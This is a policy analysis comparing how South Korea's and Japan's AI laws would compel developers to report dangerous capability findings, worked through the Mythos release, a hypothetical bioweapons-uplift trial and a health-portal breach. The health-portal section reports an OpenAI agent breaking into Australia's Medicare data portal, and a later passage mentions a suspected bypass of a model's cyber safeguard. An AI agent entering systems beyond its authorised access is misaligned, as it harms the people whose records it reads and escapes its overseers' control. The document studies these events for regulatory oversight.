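The free tool could improve safety at companies that don't have their own testers. It doesn't give the government any information, because companies that run it keep the results.

The annual report doesn't name any model that the institute has tested. It lists an in-house ability to evaluate AI as a future aim, along with an environment for third-party testing that would later let the institute assess how people might misuse frontier models. It says that the British and American institutes evaluate models with companies, and that Japan also needs to look for ways to cooperate.

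The institute may have begun its own tests since then. Under the July plan, it is to evaluate the cybersecurity performance of AI models and assess frontier models before they threaten national security. According to 日本時事新聞, by November the working group's outline described the institute as already carrying out safety evaluations of models. Neither document named a model.

The report doesn't mention receiving unpublished test results from any developer either. The most likely route for such results is a memorandum of cooperation that the institute signed with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The institute says only that the memorandum is for cooperation towards a trustworthy AI ecosystem, which could mean anything from joint seminars to early access to models. The report also mentions exchanges of views with overseas AI companies. If the institute does receive confidential findings, it would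 have good reason not to publicise them, but outsiders then can't tell whether the arrangement works. The memorandum also doesn't cover Anthropic's competitors.

The institute also plans to give technical support to Article 16 studies, citing deepfakes and copyright as examples. Its experts could help officials write precise questions about a hacking test. This might be the most useful thing they could do until they have models to test.

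### What voluntary disclosure has delivered

The table applies the five questions to Japan's voluntary channels.

| Channel | Who reports? | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 requests | Whoever officials ask | A letter or interview | Whatever officials ask for | Set by officials, not binding | None |
| Article 13 guidelines | Businesses that use or develop AI | None | General transparency towards stakeholders | None | None |
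| Code of principles | Generative AI companies that sign up | The decision to comply | Design, training and data, but not safety | Yearly update | None; a company should explain why it declines |
| Hiroshima reports | Developers that volunteer | The yearly cycle | Methods for finding and managing risks | Yearly update | None |
| Japanese AISI | Developers that agree to cooperate | Not public | Not public | Not public | None |

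These channels cover developers well. They have no compute threshold, so developers can report on small but dangerous models as well as large ones, and several frontier developers have taken part in at least one channel. South Korea's safety duty, by contrast, may not apply to any model.

These arrangements do much worse at triggering reports. None of the four whose terms are public requires a developer to report a finding when it makes one. The government learns of a finding only if the developer chooses to include it in its next yearly update or an official asks the right question. The Hiroshima answers and the code have produced, or will produce, a fair amount of information about procedures and data. That is better than nothing, but nobody would have learned about the bank test from it.

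The leading developers already publish hacking and weapons tests when they release a model, and these documents are often more informative than anything Japan asks for. Officials can read them, which could be an argument for keeping the approach voluntary. However, the documents usually come out on the day of release, too late for a Japanese bank to prepare, and the developer chooses what goes in them, so it can hide a result without breaking a promise to Japan.

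The Grok case also counts against relying on goodwill. The harm was public, several governments were investigating, and the question was fairly simple, yet X had not responded when the minister spoke to the press. A developer that wanted to keep information secret and had a release date to meet would have a much stronger reason to delay its response.

### Proposals for binding duties

Shiozaki, who had wanted to use Article 16 against OpenAI, was a state minister at the Cabinet Office by the time the working group met in October 2026. The group has seven members, including lawyers, academics and a business representative. Its outline answers part of the question of what companies would have to report. According to 日本時事新聞, it proposes two separate duties:

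1. A company would report when its AI has caused serious harm.
2. A company would also have to supply a report when the state demands one.

The first duty wouldn't cover the bank test, but the second is more promising. The group considers it essential that the government can collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred *or may occur*, which would remove the main limit of Article 16. An official who heard a rumour about the test could demand the results, and the developer could face a penalty for refusing. But without a rumour, the official would have no reason to ask.

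The group would penalize only companies that ignore a demand or order, because it doesn't want to punish developing or using AI in itself. IT之家, relaying a Kyodo report, says the aim is to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem.

The proposed rules may not cover AI models before release. They would apply to services that people in Japan already use to some extent and whose AI is capable enough to play a central role in causing serious harm. An unreleased model has no users in Japan, so its developer could argue that the government has no right to ask about it yet. At the October meeting, according to 日本時事新聞, someone pointed out that existing laws for particular industries leave model development and experiments unregulated. The group still has to decide how much of those stages the new rules should cover.

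Six companies gave evidence on 11 November, and those whose papers are public disagreed about how much to report:

- Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries, and suggested that Hiroshima reports should count towards the legal duty.
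- Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release, and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that have actually caused serious damage in Japan.
- SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted protection for trade secrets. It also warned that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if the rules didn't reach foreign ones.

Google's version would exclude the bank test. Anthropic's suggestion to count the Hiroshima reports as legal reports would save developers some work, but as long as the questionnaire covers methods, the government would get very little that it can't already read online.

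The six-monthly risk report is the best of these ideas because it wouldn't take an accident or a request to trigger it. It could still come months after the test, and the law would have to require it to include results. The working group's five-item outline doesn't include a regular report like this, but it does include a larger role for the Japanese AISI, which could give the institute the legal basis it now lacks.

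The government planned to publish its full reform plan by the end of 2026, according to IT之家. Jiji Press reported on 27 November that the government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Neither step has a public date, so the drafters still have time to add a regular report, from which officials could at least learn which results to demand.

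## Three capability findings followed through both laws

### How Seoul learned about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 companies and institutions access to a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to DigitalToday (2026), the model had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

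The South Korean government seems to have learned of this from the public announcement, as there is no sign of an earlier briefing. MSIT's first known response came a week later, when it asked roughly 30,000 companies to check their defences, as DigitalToday reported.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 14 April | MSIT asks companies to check their defences | 7 |
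| 11 May | MSIT announces a meeting with Anthropic | 34 |
| 3 June | MSIT confirms that a Korean agency has access to Mythos | 57 |
| 12 June | The United States imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends access for everyone | 66 |
| 18 June | MSIT and Anthropic sign a memorandum of understanding | 72 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 85 |

A week is shorter than any deadline MSIT has proposed for a capability finding. But the ministry could only pass on what Anthropic had chosen to publish. Ryu Je-myung, MSIT's second vice minister, told reporters at a trade fair in Seoul that the government would need some form of direct information sharing.

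### What Seoul asked for

Officials from MSIT, the foreign ministry, the intelligence service, the financial regulator and the Korean AISI met Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global policy, for the company briefing in May. They asked Anthropic to share information before it disclosed flaws in major systems, according to DigitalToday (2026). MSIT also wanted to join Glasswing.

At the meeting, MSIT introduced the AI Basic Act to Anthropic, said that the law was attracting attention around the world and asked the company to share its experience, according to Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026). There is no report that MSIT asked for Article 32 results or considered an investigation.

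In any case, the Act would have been a poor tool for getting what Seoul wanted. An official can learn from a capability finding that Mythos can break into a bank, but the bank's engineers need a list of the flaws it would use. A developer could submit excellent Article 32 results without listing any of those flaws, because they are in other companies' software and are not risks the developer has to describe individually.

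In May, South Korea looked unlikely to join Glasswing. The White House opposed any expansion of the programme, and South Korea had no memorandum with Anthropic. DigitalToday reported that Kim Myung-joo, head of the Korean AISI, had pointed out that even countries with a memorandum, such as Japan and Canada, had not been admitted. Outside the United States, only the British AI safety institute had access.

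On 29 May, the government announced a plan to spread information about AI-related flaws quickly. The National Security Office would be in charge, and MSIT would house a central situation room. The plan would help once someone in government had the information, but it created no new way to obtain it.

Four days later, Anthropic added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to the programme. The Korean members included Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public body that helps companies deal with hacking. The next day, Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* reported MSIT's confirmation.

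MSIT had planned to participate mainly through the Korean AISI, but it joined through KISA instead. KISA was a sensible choice for repairing Korean software, but the Korean AISI would have been better for measuring how dangerous the model was, which officials would need to know before the next model arrives.

### The American export controls

SK Telecom lost its access first. Within days of the expansion, the White House had Anthropic cut it off over alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Wired.

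On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards for the general public. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

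The South Korean government seems to have had no warning. Two days later, MSIT was still asking Anthropic what the order covered, according to 서 (2026), *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"*. The practical loss was small because the Korean members had barely started using the model. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding and promised to restore the service quickly.

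MSIT should have been more interested in the reason for the order than in the loss of access. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that the US government believed there was a way to bypass a safeguard against using the model to find security holes. If a safeguard fails on a publicly available model, a developer's "low" rating for the risk after safeguards may no longer be right. Korean officials apparently learned of the suspected bypass the same way the public did.

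Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June, according to *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem* (Nam, 2026). Because it has this office, Anthropic does not have to appoint a domestic agent, but MSIT can inspect records there if it suspects a breach.

The next day, MSIT and Anthropic signed their memorandum. 박종진 reported that the Korean AISI and the company would work together to evaluate models and AI agents, and that the two sides would quickly share information about flaws and threats. This was close to what Seoul had asked for in May, but the signing came six days into the suspension, when nobody in South Korea could evaluate Mythos 5.

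On 26 June, the US Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). It isn't clear whether any of them were Korean. Three days later, the South Korean government still had no clear results from its efforts to get access to the latest models, according to Ko (2026) in *US tightens AI export controls, extending restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. Washington lifted the controls on Anthropic's two models on 30 June, after 18 days.

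하정우 of the Presidential Council has since warned that such controls could return at any time and argued that South Korea must be able to build frontier models itself (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Domestic models would reduce the country's dependence on Washington, and MSIT could regulate their developers more easily. But officials would still need a way to find out what the next American model can do.

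### How Tokyo learned about Mythos

There is no public sign that the Japanese government heard about Mythos before 7 April, although Japan seemed better placed because its AISI had signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. In May, Japan was still outside Glasswing. OECD's *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026) reports that by 8 May the government was negotiating with Anthropic for access and had ordered a review of its cybersecurity strategy. That page is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is only moderate evidence.

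It isn't clear whether the negotiations succeeded. If any Japanese institution had Mythos 5 by 12 June, it lost access that day, because Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. Japanese users of Fable 5 lost access too.

No known Japanese request about Mythos relied on the AI Promotion Act, but the Act did shape the policy response. The government revised its AI Basic Plan in July with models like Mythos in mind. Under Article 18, a revision must go through the same steps as the original plan: a draft from the AI Strategic Headquarters, a Cabinet decision and publication.

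### Whether either law required a report on Mythos

In South Korea, Anthropic would have had to report if Mythos was covered AI. No public ruling has decided whether it was, and in January the government thought no existing model was covered. If the government still thought so in April, Article 32 required nothing from Anthropic, and MSIT had no suspected breach to investigate under Article 40.

Even if the Act covered Mythos, it would have worked slowly. On the narrow reading of the Act, a developer has no duty until it offers the model to someone, and Korean institutions first got access on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. There was no binding deadline for submitting Article 32 results. Under the three-month deadline in the 2025 draft notice, counted from 2 June, Anthropic's first submission would have been due on 2 September, almost five months after the announcement. The grace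 period would probably have spared Anthropic a fine for missing that deadline.

Under Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, officials could have asked Anthropic for its hacking tests at any time, and Anthropic could have refused without penalty.

The Mythos case makes voluntary disclosure look better than it usually would. Anthropic had good reasons to make the danger public because it had already decided to hold the model back and needed other companies to repair their software. A developer planning to sell the same model in May would have had good reason to stay quiet, and neither government has a tested way of learning about such a model.

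### A Korean model that helps with biological weapons

Suppose a Korean developer plans to release a general-purpose model on 17 May 2027. The model's cumulative training compute passes 10^26 FLOPs on 1 February. On 15 March, the company finishes a trial in which 40 people with some training in biology plan a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a biological weapon. Outside experts judge that 12 of the 20 plans made with the model would work, compared with 2 of the 20 made with only a search engine.

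The developer first has to decide whether its model is covered AI. The model meets the compute condition, and the trial is strong evidence of a broad and serious risk to life. The developer could best argue against coverage by saying that its model doesn't meet the condition on "most advanced" technology because American models are well ahead. The government's own doubts would support this argument, since 하정우 has asked whether the country's foundation model project can still narrow the gap with frontier models. But a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help someone make a weapon, so MSIT should resist this argument.

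If the model is covered, the developer must submit its Article 32 results, but no rule in force sets a deadline. Under the 2025 draft, the deadline could fall on three different dates, depending on when the duty starts and whether the one-month rule for new risks would apply before the first submission. This assumes that the developer confirms coverage on the day the duty starts.

| Reading | MSIT must receive the results by | Compared with release |
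|---|---|---|
| The duty starts during training, and the one-month rule applies at once | 15 April | 32 days before |
| The duty starts during training, but nothing is due before the first submission | 1 May | 16 days before |
| The duty starts at release, and nothing is due before the first submission | 17 August | 92 days after |

The four-month difference between the first and last rows matters far more than most of what companies and MSIT have argued about in the Draft Notice. With a month's warning, MSIT could ask the Korean AISI to repeat the trial, urge the developer to strengthen its filter, and warn companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully. In August, it could take the same steps, but the public would already have been using the model for three months.

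MSIT couldn't stop the release on any of these readings, and it might receive only a risk rating rather than the trial's results.

The 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents doesn't apply because the trial, like the bank test, isn't an incident. South Korea's law against biological weapons is also unlikely to apply, because it regulates dangerous agents and toxins, not the results of AI tests.

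If the developer belongs to the national foundation model project, MSIT could more simply make state support conditional on the developer reporting any dangerous test result within a set time, such as a week. The state supports the companies in that project and evaluates their models, and MSIT announced the first round of results in January 2026. The reporting requirement would be a contract term rather than a rule for everyone, so MSIT wouldn't need the National Assembly or the Draft Notice. It would also work for a model below 10^26 FLOPs.

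### The same model in Japan

Now suppose that the developer is Japanese and everything else is the same. It never has to report the trial, before or after release.

| Question | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | The developer, if its model is covered AI | Nobody has to, but officials can ask the developer |
| What triggers the report? | Meeting the three conditions, not the trial itself | A letter from an official |
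| What must it contain? | Risks and safeguards, but perhaps not the trial's results | Whatever the letter asks for, if the developer agrees |
| By when? | No date in force | Any date the official chooses, but it isn't binding |
| What is the penalty for silence? | A corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won if the developer ignores it | None |

Japan's duty to cooperate already applies in March. An official who heard about the trial on 22 March could write to the developer that day and ask for an answer by 5 April, six weeks before release. A willing developer might therefore tell the Japanese government sooner than the Korean rules would require it to tell the Korean government. But in this case only the developer and its testers know about the trial, so no official would know to ask about it.

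Japan's law also works better if the model is smaller. If the model were trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOPs, the Korean developer would have no duty under Article 32, but a Japanese official could still send the same letter.

The planned amendment to Japan's law might not change the result. The proposed safety duty would cover AI that could help with biological terrorism, but it might not apply before release. A bill that reaches the Diet in early 2027 would probably not be in force by 15 March anyway.

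Like South Korea's government, Japan's could attach reporting conditions to its support for the industry. Article 12 of the AI Promotion Act, as translated by Japanese Law Translation, has the government expand shared computing facilities and data sets and make them widely available to developers. The article doesn't mention conditions, but a contract for using those facilities could require developers to tell the Japanese AISI about dangerous results. A company that paid for all its own computing could still withhold such results.

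### An AI agent in a government health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia now plans compulsory incident reports, independent evaluations of frontier AI and a dedicated regulator, 김동원 reported.

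Neither account gives exact days, so the delay between the breach and OpenAI telling the government could have been anywhere from 63 days (30 June to 1 September) to 121 days (1 June to 30 September).

Suppose instead that the agent broke into the portal of South Korea's National Health Insurance Service on 15 June and read some patients' records. Suppose also that the Draft Notice was in force and that the agent ran on covered AI. The deadlines would depend on when OpenAI became aware of the breach:

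| OpenAI becomes aware on | First report | Initial response | Results of handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 16 June | 23 June | 1 July |
| 1 September | 2 September | 9 September | 17 September |

If OpenAI knew in June that its agent had broken into a government website, MSIT would have learned of it about eleven weeks sooner under the Draft Notice than from a report in early September. If OpenAI found out only in September, the Draft Notice would have made almost no difference. But Article 32 also requires a system for monitoring incidents, so MSIT could ask why the company had taken eleven weeks to notice the break-in.

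OpenAI could still argue that the model behind the agent wasn't covered AI, or that the company had not yet offered the agent to anyone. If the agent gained access but read no personal information, there was probably no incident to report. That gap is troubling because the direct effects in Australia were also minor.

The Draft Notice was not in force by early December 2026, so a Korean breach that month would have no 24-hour reporting deadline under the AI Basic Act. South Korea's privacy law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious leaks of personal data, but that duty falls on the body that holds the records. The insurance service would have to notice the intrusion first, and it might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

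The Draft Notice might even cover the real breach in Australia. The definitions that BSA quotes refer to harm to "a person" and don't require the person to be in South Korea. If OpenAI sold the same covered AI to Korean customers, MSIT could argue that the company had to report the Australian incident in South Korea too. OpenAI could reply that the Act applies to conduct abroad only if that conduct affects the South Korean market or users. MSIT should settle this in the final notice, because a breach abroad may be its best warning.

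### The same breach in Japan

If the portal were Japanese, OpenAI could wait until September to report the breach, or never report it, without violating the AI Promotion Act. Japan's privacy law requires the body that holds the records to report a serious leak promptly, in practice within three to five days of learning about it. But like the Korean insurance service, that body would have to discover the leak itself.

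Once Japanese officials knew about the breach, Article 16 would fit it better than it fits Mythos or the biological trial. If the agent read patients' records, the breach has already harmed those patients' rights, and the article directs the state to analyse such cases. Officials could ask OpenAI how the agent got in, whether it entered other sites and when the company found out.

Under the working group's proposal, a company would have to report when its AI caused serious harm. OpenAI could say that the breach's minor effects were not serious harm and not report it until asked. The proposed power to demand a report when serious harm *may* occur would be more useful, because an official who knew of the breach could argue that a similar breach of another portal might cause serious harm.

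### The three cases in both countries

In the table, "possible on request" means the law gives officials a basis for asking, but the developer can refuse. "No channel" means the law neither requires a report nor gives officials a basis for asking, though they can still write an informal letter. South Korea's results vary more than Japan's because MSIT can investigate only a suspected breach of the Act.

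| Case | Country | Result | Does it depend on the Draft Notice? | Does it depend on a disputed reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | South Korea | No channel, on the government's view in January | No | Yes. If Mythos is covered AI, Anthropic must submit Article 32 results |
| Mythos | Japan | Report possible on request | No | Yes. Some argue that Article 16 applies only after harm |
| Biological weapons trial | South Korea | Report required | Only for the date and contents | Yes, on whether the technology is "most advanced" and whether the duty starts before release |
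| Biological weapons trial | Japan | Report possible on request | No | Yes, for the same reason as Mythos |
| Health portal | South Korea | Report required within 24 hours of awareness | Yes. Without it, the breach has no deadline of its own | Yes, on whether the agent is covered AI and whether a breach with minor effects is an incident |
| Health portal | Japan | Report possible on request | No | Only if the agent read no personal records |
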